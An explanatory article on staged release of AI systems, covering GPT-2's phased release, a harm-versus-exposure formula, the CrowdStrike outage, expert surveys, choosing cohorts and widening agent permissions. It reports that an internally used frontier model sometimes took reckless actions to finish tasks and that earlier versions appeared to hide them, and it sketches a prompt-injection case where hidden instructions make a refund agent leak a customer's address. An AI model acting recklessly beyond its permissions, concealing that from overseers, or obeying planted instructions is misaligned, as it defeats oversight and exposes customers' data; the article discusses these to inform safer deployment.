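# Staged deployment of AI systems and the open-source tools that support it

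## What staged deployment is and where it came from

Staged deployment, also called phased release or staged release, means releasing an AI system in steps, with a safety check before adding users or capabilities. These checks can catch faults before they have had many chances to do harm. For example, a company might give a new model to a few hundred testers, then to its paying customers and then to everyone, stopping if it finds a serious fault.

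A stage is a period in which a fixed group of users, the cohort, has a fixed set of capabilities. A gate is a check between stages, with a pass mark and a named decision-maker. Exposure is the number of uses, per day or in total, in which a fault could do harm. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 uses. A cohort of 100 people who each send ten requests a day will encounter the fault about once in ten days. If the model were released to the public and received ten million requests a day, users would encounter it about a thousand times on the first day.

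Both developers and deployers stage their releases. A developer trains a model and decides who outside the company may use it. A deployer builds a product on a model, often someone else's, as when a bank adds an assistant to its website. A deployer usually has no say over the model itself, but it can choose which customers see the assistant first and whether the assistant may only answer questions or also move money.

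### The definition and its place among safety measures

*The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, defines staged deployment as protocols that deploy systems in stages, "requiring safety validation before expanding user access or capabilities". Its examples are limited access programmes through an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to a model), gradual growth of the user base, assessments of capability against a threshold, validation checkpoints before deployment, and treating model updates as new deployments. Staged deployment is one of 23 subcategories in the taxonomy, which covers measures that governments, standards bodies and researchers have proposed against the risks of AI.

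The last example matters to both developers and deployers. An update replaces the system that passed the earlier gates, and unless the new version is checked again, all existing users get it at once without that check. This can happen even when a deployer has changed nothing, because the developer has changed the model its product uses.

Few published frameworks discuss staged deployment in detail. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 mitigations (actions that make a risk less likely or less severe) from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. Eight mitigations, just under 1%, from five documents were classified as staged deployment, compared with 127 classified as testing and auditing.

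The figure of eight understates how much attention the parts of staging receive. A staged release needs access controls, monitoring and a way to roll back, and in the taxonomy these fall under access management (23 mitigations), post-deployment monitoring (50) and incident response (30). *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the MIT AI Risk Initiative's earlier version of the study, cautions that its choice of category boundaries affects the counts, and that frequency need not reflect importance or adoption. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), which extends the taxonomy with measures that organisations took in real AI incidents, criticises the original for relying on published literature alone. Saeri and colleagues did not assess whether any of the measures work. They also note that their 13 documents focus less on purchasers and users of AI than on the organisations that build or deploy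 the most capable systems, so the documents will be less useful to a bank with a website assistant than to a frontier developer.

### What an organisation can stage

An organisation can widen a release in three independent ways. It can admit more people. It can let the system do more, such as sending emails as well as drafting them. It can also give users more access to the model itself, moving from a web page where they type questions to a file they can download and run on their own machines.

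*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out the best-known scale for releasing a model, with six levels of access. At one end is the fully closed system, which nobody outside the developer can use. Next come staged release, hosted access through the developer's own interface, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable access, and full openness, in which the training data and code are public too. The scale covers three things: access to the model, including its weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour); components that help outsiders analyse its risks, such as evaluation results and information about the training data; and components that help them replicate it, such as training code. A developer can publish some of these and hold back others.

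Staged release fits this scale a little awkwardly because it is a way of moving between levels, while the other five are levels at which a release can stay. Solaiman partly acknowledges this by classifying systems according to their original release, so GPT-2, the language model whose history follows, counts as staged even though anyone can now download it.

A stage has real users, unlike a test environment, where engineers supply the inputs and nobody depends on the outputs. Those users may have purposes the engineers haven't thought of, and a wrong answer can harm someone. The terms are easy to confuse because software engineers often call their final test copy of a system a "staging environment".

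Most of the machinery for running stages comes from ordinary software engineering, where companies used it long before they had language models to release:

- Shadow deployment means running a new system on real inputs while recording its outputs and not using them. The organisation sees how the system would have behaved, and users continue to get the old system's answers.
- In a canary release, a small share of live traffic, perhaps 1%, goes to the new version. Engineers compare its errors with those of the old version before they raise the share.
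- A feature flag is a switch in the software that turns a function on for chosen users without a new release. The same switch can turn it off again.
- Rollback returns users to an earlier version or withdraws their access. It works only as long as the organisation controls the running copy, so a developer cannot roll back a model that people have downloaded.

### The release of GPT-2

In AI, the practice goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could take the opening of a text and continue it in coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had built four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values that training adjusts. It worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse, so it released the four over nine months, starting with the smallest.

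| Date (2019) | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of a report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and the code of a stronger detector |

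*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained the reasoning behind staged release. Larger models wrote coherent text more reliably, so findings from a smaller version could inform the decision about whether to release the next larger one. The delay also gave outsiders time, and according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to use it to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models.

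OpenAI made research agreements with four institutions and gave them the larger models, or a secure interface to them, before releasing those models to the public, which had a weaker model in the meantime. In the terms of later practice, these partners were a small first cohort. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on statistical detection. Partners had to report progress every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submission. OpenAI could refuse publication only on safety grounds.

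To measure credibility, the Cornell work by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave three versions of GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations with each and picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the picks from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions around 75% of the time, statistically similar to the figure for real articles from the newspaper. A follow-up study replaced the hand-picking with an automatic filter, which is closer to how a spammer would work, and found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. Readers who noticed inaccuracies often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Measured by credibility, the larger improvement had already reached the public in August, so holding back the last version until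 November protected readers from comparatively little.

Results on detection were more encouraging, with qualifications. The simple detector from May separated GPT-2's freely sampled text from human text with 88% accuracy for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. By November OpenAI had trained a stronger detector, based on a language model called RoBERTa, which recognised text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy. The test set was half human and half machine text, which makes a detector look more reliable than it would be where machine text is rare. If one text in a hundred came from a machine, and errors were equally likely on both kinds, a 95% accurate detector would wrongly flag about five human texts for every machine text it caught. Adversaries could also make detection harder by training GPT-2 further. When OpenAI did this with Amazon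 reviews and used the original model as the detector, accuracy fell from 83–85% to 76%. The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and an existing detector missed most of the output, though it almost never flagged human writing.

OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical understanding, which had declined by mid-May. It also found a few explicit public plans, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. This is weak evidence of safety because state agencies and organised criminals do not plan on open forums, and Solaiman and colleagues say their monitoring could not rule out work by such groups. The record also cannot show that staging prevented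 anything, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released all four versions immediately. Several of the Cornell and Middlebury researchers also co-wrote the report, so the evaluation was not independent of OpenAI.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but with little that would later be called a gate, since it stated no threshold that a version had to meet before release. It explained each release by citing considerations that had raised its confidence, including how little misuse it had seen, the benefits users had found and what its partners had learned. In its report, OpenAI said that weighing harms against benefits was difficult and called for principled frameworks for making such decisions.

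Meanwhile, other people were rebuilding GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November OpenAI conceded that secrecy would no longer work, since it had described the method and motivated people could reproduce it. It had also been largely unable to find out how far other replication efforts had got. Delaying a release is useful only until somebody else publishes an equivalent model, and OpenAI had to set its timetable without knowing when that would happen.

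Some researchers thought that withholding the larger models was a mistake. Rowan Zellers and colleagues had built Grover, a system that both wrote fake news and detected it, and the largest version recognised text from the Grover family with 92% accuracy. They argued that developers should release large generators because defenders need them. OpenAI answered that release also helps attackers and that no defence is impenetrable. Its experiments weakened their argument further, because RoBERTa, which does not generate text, made a better detector than a version of GPT-2 of equivalent capacity. Detectors did need examples of the larger models' writing, but OpenAI had published those in May, six months before it released the largest model. Despite arguing for release, the Grover team also released its model in increments and gave other researchers early access.

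Another objection is that a developer who picks its own early users may miss uses that would have occurred to others, and that outside auditors may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. OpenAI's partnerships also had practical limits, because it had to negotiate each agreement in detail and each additional partner made a leak more likely.

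### From model size to users and capabilities

OpenAI offered its next large language model, GPT-3, through an API. The weights stayed on the company's servers, and at first outsiders could only send text and receive text back. Each stage of GPT-2's release had permanently given the public a larger model. With an API, a developer can instead admit users in groups, monitor what they do, limit their requests and revoke their access. It can also add functions later, such as letting customers train the model further on their own data. OpenAI took a similar approach with the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, offering it first through its own interface and seven months later through an API.

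Staging by access depends on keeping the weights secure. Stability AI also began with hosted access when it introduced its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and it intended to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch, ending the staging before the company chose to. Developers have continued to publish downloadable models since GPT-2, but they still cannot undo the release of a model's weights.

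Solaiman, who was also the first author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2, found that closed and limited access to language models became more common after 2019, especially for powerful models from large companies. The drawbacks are that outside researchers can examine less of a hosted system than of one they can download, and that the developer alone decides who may use the hosted system and for what. By 2025, the MIT definition included expanding user access and capabilities step by step, but did not mention model size. In 2026, developers also ran limited previews, which were open only to users whom the developer or a government had selected.

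## Deciding whether staging will reduce the harm

Before an organisation plans stages, it has to decide whether they would prevent enough harm to justify the wait. A small first stage helps if staff notice a fault during it and withdraw the system before the fault reaches everyone. It helps much less if the harm appears only after that stage, or if even one case would be unacceptable.

### How a small stage limits harm

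The total harm from a fault is roughly the harm that occurs before anyone notices it, plus the harm that occurs while the organisation responds:

H ≈ k + r × T

Here H is the number of people harmed, k is the number of harmful events it takes to notice the fault, r is the number of harmful events per day, and T is the number of days between noticing the fault and withdrawing the system.

In an invented example, an assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day, and a fault harms one person in every 2,000 conversations. The company needs ten cases to notice the fault and then a day to withdraw the assistant. If everyone has access, the fault harms 50 people a day. The company sees ten cases within about five hours, and the fault harms another 50 people during the day of withdrawal, for a total of 60. If the company instead sends 1% of conversations to the assistant, the fault harms one person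 every two days. Ten cases then take 20 days, but the day of withdrawal adds only half a case on average, for a total of 10.5.

| Share of conversations | People harmed per day | Time until ten cases | Harmed during withdrawal | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 5 hours | 50 | 60 |
| 10% | 5 | 2 days | 5 | 15 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 4 days | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 20 days | 0.5 | 10.5 |

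In every row, ten people are harmed before the company knows about the fault. Staging does not reduce that number, and it delays detection, but it does reduce the number of people harmed while the company responds. Most of this reduction comes from cutting the share from 100% to 10%, which spares 45 people. Cutting it further to 1% spares four or five more and delays detection by another 18 days.

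How much staging helps therefore depends heavily on how fast the organisation can respond. If the company could switch the assistant off in ten minutes, full release would harm between ten and eleven people, about the same as the 1% stage. If withdrawal took a week, perhaps because customers had built the assistant into their own products, full release would harm 360 people and the 1% stage 13.5. Against a fault like this one, small stages mainly help organisations that lack a fast, tested off switch.

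A stage that ends too early may not reduce the harm. Suppose the company runs its 1% stage for only a week. It will see three or four cases, too few to recognise the fault, and will open the assistant to everyone. The remaining cases needed to recognise it will arrive within a few hours, the assistant will harm another 50 people during the day it takes to withdraw it, and the total will be 60 again.

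The example assumes that noticing the fault takes ten cases whatever the size of the stage, but a small stage could raise or lower that number. Ten complaints in one morning look like a pattern, whereas ten spread over three weeks may reach different employees who never compare them. But staff can also monitor a small stage more closely, since they might manage to read 1,000 conversations a day but not 100,000. If close reading let them recognise the fault after two cases, the 1% stage would last four days and harm two or three people.

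### The CrowdStrike outage

An accident in non-AI software shows what can happen when a company skips staged deployment. CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a file of new detection rules to all customers at once, and the file crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes (04:09 to 05:27 UTC), according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's count. That was under 1% of all Windows devices, but TechTarget's report *CrowdStrike* lists hospitals and airlines among the organisations that suffered major disruption.

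CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a software version from February, which defined 21 input fields for a certain type of rule but supplied only 20 values. The tests and the first live files used a wildcard in the last field, which matches any value, so the software never tried to read the missing one. In July, one of the new rules required a specific value in that field. The software read past the end of its data and, because it ran in the core of the operating system, crashed the whole machine. Several earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble, but that was no evidence that a file using the last field differently would be safe.

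CrowdStrike already staged its main software. According to its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024), new versions went first to its employees, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company released its detection rules separately, without those stages. An AI company could leave the same gap by staging each new model but changing the assistant's standing instructions for all users at once.

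On average, the file brought down about 109,000 machines a minute. Had CrowdStrike first sent it to 1% of the machines that crashed, it could have brought down at most 85,000, however long the company took to react. The limit is less firm in the invented example, because the same people keep using the assistant and the harm grows until someone withdraws the assistant.

After the outage, CrowdStrike began deploying its rules in stages. A new rule must pass a canary test and then moves through successively wider groups of machines, which the company calls rings. In each ring, engineers collect data on crashes, false alarms and performance before the rule moves to the next, and they roll it back if they find a problem. The company also gave customers control over when and where they receive new rules.

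The outage also shows the limits of rollback. Withdrawing the file kept it from reaching more machines but did not repair those already stuck crashing and restarting. On 29 July, ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that the number of its Windows installations online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, a difference close to the normal weekly variation.

The CrowdStrike comparison makes staging look somewhat more effective than it would be for AI. The computers crashed soon after they received the file, and a crash is obvious. Faults in an AI system often affect only some conversations, and a user who receives bad advice may not realise it. A 1% stage would probably have exposed CrowdStrike's fault within minutes, whereas the fault in the hypothetical assistant took 20 days to show.

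### Harms that a small stage can miss

Some faults affect only certain users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that language models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data. If one user in 200 speaks such a language, a random cohort of 100 users will more often than not include no speakers. The organisation can recruit speakers deliberately, but only if it has already guessed that language matters.

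Other harms build up over many conversations. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over several months and many separate chats, ChatGPT had given him harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. They point out that developers evaluate many controls on model behaviour over short interactions, while the most severe harms can develop gradually. A two-week stage in which staff score conversations one at a time would be a poor way to find this kind of harm. Keeping the same users in the stage for longer and reviewing each person's conversations together would work better, but it would lengthen the delay and intrude more on users' privacy.

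Some effects depend on how many people use a system. Schools can carry on as before if 1% of students have an assistant that writes essays, but they may have to change how they teach and examine if every student has one. Releasing the assistant to a random 1% of the population will not reveal this effect, but an organisation could give it to every student in one town and compare that town with similar ones. This works for local effects, but less well for national ones such as a flood of disinformation across the country, which a trial in one town cannot reproduce.

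Staging may not reduce the harm from deliberate misuse, because the people responsible can choose when to act. A preview has few users, and the developer often knows who they are and can revoke their access. Someone planning a fraud therefore has good reason to behave well during the preview or wait for general release. The fault they exploit then causes its first harm when everyone has access.

The usual remedy is red teaming, in which people attack a system on the developer's behalf to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. A developer can also use the early stages to give defenders a head start, for example by letting software maintainers use a model that is good at finding flaws to search their own code. But red teams miss things. Ziosi and colleagues describe red teaming as dependent on skill and often not rigorous in practice, and cite a public competition that gathered more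 than 60,000 successful attacks on models already in use at seven companies. Developers therefore have to keep monitoring for misuse after full release.

A small stage is unlikely to reveal rare catastrophes. If the invented assistant contributed to a disaster once in ten million conversations, full release would produce one about every 100 days. The 1% stage would produce one about every 27 years, so a month without a disaster at that stage would be almost no evidence of safety. Developers can test directly for the ability that would make such a disaster possible, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. They can also look for near misses, which are more common than disasters. Both approaches require someone to have thought of the disaster in advance, and a stage without a disaster may make people more confident than the evidence warrants.

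If harm cannot be undone, even the cases that reveal the fault may be unacceptable. Staging reduces the number of further deaths or emptied bank accounts, but the formula still begins with k, which is at least one whenever detection depends on real harm. An organisation can avoid that first case by not giving the system the power to cause harm. Shadow deployment removes that power completely because nobody acts on the system's outputs, but it cannot show how users would have reacted to them. A less restrictive option is to let an assistant draft payments for a person to approve, which works only if the person actually checks them. Staging helps least when the release itself is irreversible, as when a developer publishes a model's weights.

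Finally, releasing a system to outside users in stages does not reduce harm that occurs before the first of them gets access. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about their public releases. A developer can treat internal use as a stage with its own gate, but outsiders currently have few ways to check whether it has.

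In all these cases, staging also leaves the fault in place. According to Ziosi and colleagues, safety engineers in fields such as nuclear power first try to make the design inherently safe, then add protective devices, and only then rely on instructions to users. Limiting the number of people exposed does none of these things. It gives the company time to find unknown faults, but a company that already knows of a serious fault should generally fix it before releasing the system to even a small group.

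### The costs of delay and unequal access

Staging also withholds a working system from people who would benefit from it. Suppose the invented assistant prevents an equally serious harm in one conversation out of 20,000, or five a day at full release. If it has no fault, running it at 1% for 20 days leaves about 99 of these harms unprevented. If it has the fault, the same stage spares about 50 people. A two-day stage at 10% would leave nine harms unprevented if there is no fault, and spare 45 people if there is. Unless a serious fault is very likely, the larger, shorter stage is better here, even though it harms a few more people if there is a fault. Users lose less by waiting when they already have an earlier version that works nearly as well.

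Delaying a security update can be dangerous. CrowdStrike sends out detection rules separately from its main software so that customers' defences can keep up with new methods of attack. Each rule now spends time in every ring, so machines in the outer rings get it later. A company that stages an AI safety fix faces the same tradeoff, because users outside the first cohort keep running the faulty version until the fix reaches them.

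A developer that waits may also lose customers to a rival that does not, and the public may end up using the rival's less carefully tested system anyway. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop, held alongside an expert survey, where participants named this kind of problem as an obstacle to good safety practice in general. They said companies might give up profit for safety only if their competitors did so too. If every leading developer had to stage its releases, each would lose less by waiting, although users would still go without the benefits in the meantime.

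Staging makes access unequal, and the first cohort receives both the benefits and the faults of a new system. If a developer admits its largest business customers first, they gain a head start over smaller competitors. If it tries new versions on users of a free product first, people who cannot afford the paid one bear more of the risk. Choosing users at random spreads the benefits and faults more fairly, but the developer can then no longer select people who are good at finding faults or well placed to recover from them. Sometimes unequal access is the purpose of the stage, as when defenders receive a model before potential attackers do. The developer then has to justify who counts as a defender.

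### What experts think of staging

Two surveys of experts included staged deployment in a long list of safety measures. They recorded opinions about what companies should do or what would work, not the effect of an actual release.

In spring 2023, Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 92 specialists to take a survey, and 51 replied. About half of the respondents worked at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The others came mainly from universities, think tanks and non-profit organisations. Respondents rated 50 statements about what AGI companies should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement on staging was that companies should begin with few applications and few users, and expand as confidence in the model's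 safety grows.

Forty-seven of the 51 respondents (92%) agreed with staging, 49% strongly and 43% somewhat. Two disagreed, both strongly. But respondents agreed with nearly everything on the list. Staging's average rating was 1.33, slightly below the 1.39 average for all 50 statements, and Schuett and colleagues listed it 34th. Assessing risks before deployment came first, with 1.90. Two related practices had less support than staging. Eighty percent agreed with repeating the risk assessment after a significant update, and 14% disagreed. Of the 36 people who answered the question about treating internal use much like external release, 78% agreed.

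Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons. They suspect the statements on deployment were too general to attract strong agreement, because the right approach depends on the circumstances. They also think the abstract wording raised agreement across the whole survey, since people can support a principle while disagreeing about how to apply it. For example, respondents did not have to specify how small the first stage should be or how long everyone else should wait.

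The second survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. Specialists in AI safety made up the largest group, and the rest worked on critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons or discrimination. The table shows the share who somewhat or strongly agreed that deploying powerful models in stages would reduce each risk.

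| Risk | Agreed that staging would reduce it | Place among the 27 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | 62% | 22nd |
| Disruption of critical sectors | 59% | 21st |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | 58% | Joint 14th |
| Negative effects on democratic processes | 51% | Joint 13th |

More experts expected staging to help against weapons than against any other risk, but its rank among the measures was lowest there because they rated most of the others even higher. Support for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information reached 91% in that area. The ranking is consistent with small stages being weak against rare catastrophes and patient attackers, but it doesn't show that the experts had those problems in mind.

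Each expert also chose the ten measures that would work best together, and 41% included staging. Uuk and colleagues then named eight priority measures, based on how often experts chose each one and how strongly they agreed that it would work across all four risks. Staging was not one of the eight, though only one fewer expert chose it than chose the least popular of them, filtering dangerous inputs and outputs (42%). Agreement that the measure would work differed more, reaching 84% for filtering in its best area, compared with 62% for staging.

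Some experts explained their ten choices by saying they favoured measures that slow the arrival of powerful capabilities in society, or iterative measures that stop risks from escalating. Staging fits both descriptions. Many others preferred measures that outsiders can check, such as independent audits and whistleblower protection, because a company may overlook risks out of bias. This counts against staging as it is usually done, with the developer choosing the users, collecting the evidence and deciding whether to continue. Several experts also warned against relying too heavily on particular technical measures. The experts were commenting on their whole sets of ten, so their comments explain the result for staging only indirectly.

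The two surveys asked different questions, so the drop from 92% to between 51% and 62% does not mean that experts lost faith in staging. Schuett and colleagues asked whether companies should do it, and Uuk and colleagues asked whether it would effectively reduce a particular risk. Someone can reasonably say yes to the first and be unsure about the second. The samples also differed, since only 8% of the later respondents worked in industry. Those who took part from Uuk and colleagues' target sample of 303 people may also be unusually worried about AI. Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well under competent regulators, so voluntary staging by a company in a hurry would presumably reduce risk less.

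No published study appears to have measured how much harm staging an AI release prevented. Uuk and colleagues call for empirical evidence on whether the measures in their survey work. As with GPT-2, it is hard to find a comparison. A developer's next model differs in many other ways, and giving early access to a random group would reveal only the model's effects on its users. A developer could estimate the harm under full release by recording each fault it found during a stage, how often the fault did harm and how long the response took, and then applying the formula above. The developer would still have to guess how many cases it would have taken to notice the same fault if everyone had been using the system.

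## Choosing the stages and the first users

An organisation staging a release has to choose who gets the system first, what the system may do for them, and how to widen both. People who can cope with faults should generally get access first. Each stage should also produce evidence that earlier stages could not, because otherwise it only adds delay.

### The order of the stages

A full sequence has five stages, though many releases skip one or more of them.

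| Stage | New evidence | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside the organisation | How the system behaves in real work over days or weeks | The organisation's own code, data and accounts |
| Outside testers | Faults and kinds of misuse that staff did not think of | Mostly test systems, plus anything the testers leak |
| Vetted partners | Whether the system is useful, and which faults ordinary work brings up | The partners' systems and their customers |
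| A small share of the public | How typical users behave, and how often they meet faults | People who may not recognise a fault or recover from it |
| Everyone | Rare faults, organised misuse and effects on society | All users, and people who never use the system |

Outside testers try to make the AI system fail, usually in a test environment and within a few weeks. Partners use it for their own work, so they learn whether its answers are useful and how much effort it takes to check them. A system that does well with one group can still do badly with the other.

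A deployer can follow the same order on a smaller scale. The bank with a website assistant might first let its own staff question the assistant, then pay a security firm to attack it. Instead of partners, it could use its call centre, where employees would read the assistant's answer before deciding what to tell the customer. This stage uses real questions, but an employee can stop a wrong answer before it reaches the customer. Only after this stage would the bank show the assistant to 1% of website visitors.

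### Internal use as the first stage

Employees are convenient first users because they are easy to reach, can describe a fault in technical detail and usually have an older tool to fall back on. But they are unlike customers. Bank staff, for example, know the bank's products and call them by their proper names, so an assistant may answer their questions well and then misinterpret customers' questions.

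Internal use carries a further risk at an AI developer, because the new model works on the company's own code, security and future models. Anthropic faced this risk with Claude Mythos Preview, which proved exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic says early signs in training worried it enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, the first time it had done so. The review was meant to assure the company that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced access for outsiders.

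A day of tests can't show what happens over weeks of work. Staff came to trust the model and often gave it more permissions and less supervision than earlier models. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, it took reckless measures on rare occasions to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions of it sometimes appeared to hide that they had done so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved those earlier versions, though Anthropic did not think the behaviour had entirely disappeared. Internal use therefore exposed serious faults before partners received the final model. It also shows why a falling fault rate can mislead, since a model that fails half as often may do just as much damage if it can reach twice as many systems unsupervised.

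Anthropic has since added a restriction on what staff may use a new model for. In a 30 November 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He also recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company had also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

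Under the rule, internal research on alignment, security and safety may begin immediately, while other internal uses must wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and that outsiders can't see whether it follows the rule. The first objection is hard to answer because a better method of training a model to follow instructions may make it both safer and more capable. As for the second, an outside evaluator with access to the company's records could at least check the dates. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, so such a check is conceivable. Even if Anthropic follows the rule, the two-week wait will help only if staff use it to look for problems and can extend it when they find one.

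### Choosing the cohort

Random selection gives the best estimate of how often typical users will encounter a fault, but it can easily miss people who intend fraud or who speak less common languages. The organisation should normally select people instead of individual conversations, so that each user keeps the same version and staff can notice harms that build up over time.

Volunteers have agreed to take a risk and tend to report faults more diligently than the public, but they are also likely to be more experienced and more forgiving. Suppose experienced users and beginners use the system equally often, but experienced users encounter a fault in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and beginners, who phrase their requests less clearly, in 5. If 90% of volunteers are experienced, the organisation will measure 1.4 faults per 1,000 conversations. If only 30% of the public are experienced, the rate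 after general release will be 3.8.

The organisation can correct for this if it records each volunteer's experience. It calculates the fault rate separately for each group, then weights the rates by the groups' shares of the public:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8

Weighting corrects only for differences the organisation has recorded, and only if the cohort includes some people of each kind. If the cohort had no fraudsters, for example, weighting cannot show how fraudsters behave.

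Experts notice faults that other people miss. A security engineer can tell that a suggested fix leaves a program open to attack, but a beginner may install it. Testing a system only with engineers therefore shows little about how much harm a bad fix would do if beginners installed it.

Verifying users' identities discourages misuse, but hostile users can wait for general release, so seeing little misuse in an early stage is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos Preview. It normally tests its safeguards partly through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways around them, and partly by studying hostile groups. Because so few people had the new model, both had to rely on models that were already generally available.

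Some developers give defenders access first so that they have a head start on attackers. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives early access to organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Governments can also influence who the first users are. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

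No single group of users will reveal everything a developer needs to know. The developer could give verified experts the full system, give a random sample of the public a restricted version, and pay a red team to attack both. The experts would show what the system can do at its best, the random sample would show how often ordinary people encounter faults, and the red team would stand in for the hostile users missing from the other two groups.

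### Limiting what the system can do

A developer can safely admit more users if the system can do less for each of them. The simplest restriction is a rate limit, which caps the number of requests each user can send. If 1,000 users may each send 50 requests a day, the total is at most 50,000, and at that volume a fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests will appear about five times a day. A rate limit also slows an attacker, unless the attacker can easily open more accounts.

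A second restriction blocks dangerous topics. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it blocked some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and sent them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A developer can use this approach to offer one model at several levels of capability without training separate models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but only vetted users get Mythos. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards have a small effect on most scientists' work but a much larger effect on someone whose work consists mainly of blocked tasks.

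A developer can also restrict which results users receive. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes a service in which Mythos 5 examines software but returns only certain results, such as a description of a flaw or a suggested repair. It rejects requests to carry out an attack. More organisations can therefore benefit from the model's skill without being able to direct it freely, though a description of a flaw can still help an attacker who has obtained somebody else's code.

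Where possible, an organisation should add users and capabilities at different times. If it doubles the number of users on the day it first lets an assistant send emails, and complaints then rise, staff will not know which change caused the increase.

### Widening an agent's permissions

Restrictions matter most for agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or moving money. Agents commonly move through three levels of permission: they only read, then they propose actions for a person to approve, then they act independently. For example, an online shop's agent could first only read refund requests, then propose refunds for staff to approve, and later issue refunds independently.

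At first the agent reads customers' messages and orders and records the refund it would give, while staff decide each case as before. The shop can compare the two decisions without risking any money. Even with read-only access, the agent could leak customers' data. A hostile message might contain hidden instructions telling the agent to copy someone's address into a web link and open it, which would send the address to whoever runs the site. It is safer to let the agent read private data only when it has no way to send that data out.

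Next, the agent prepares each refund and an employee approves or rejects it. The shop learns how often employees correct the agent and why. Employees may stop reading carefully after a few hundred good proposals, so a low rejection rate could mean that the agent is reliable or that reviewers have become careless. The shop can check by occasionally inserting a wrong proposal and seeing whether reviewers catch it. The approval screen should show the exact amount and account, because the agent's summary may contain the same mistake as the refund itself.

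Finally, the agent makes some refunds itself. The shop might start with refunds below £20 and a total of £500 a day, sending larger ones to an employee. The daily limit caps how much the agent can pay out if something goes wrong. The shop should set permissions for each tool separately. An agent that sends delivery updates without supervision may still need approval to change a customer's bank details.

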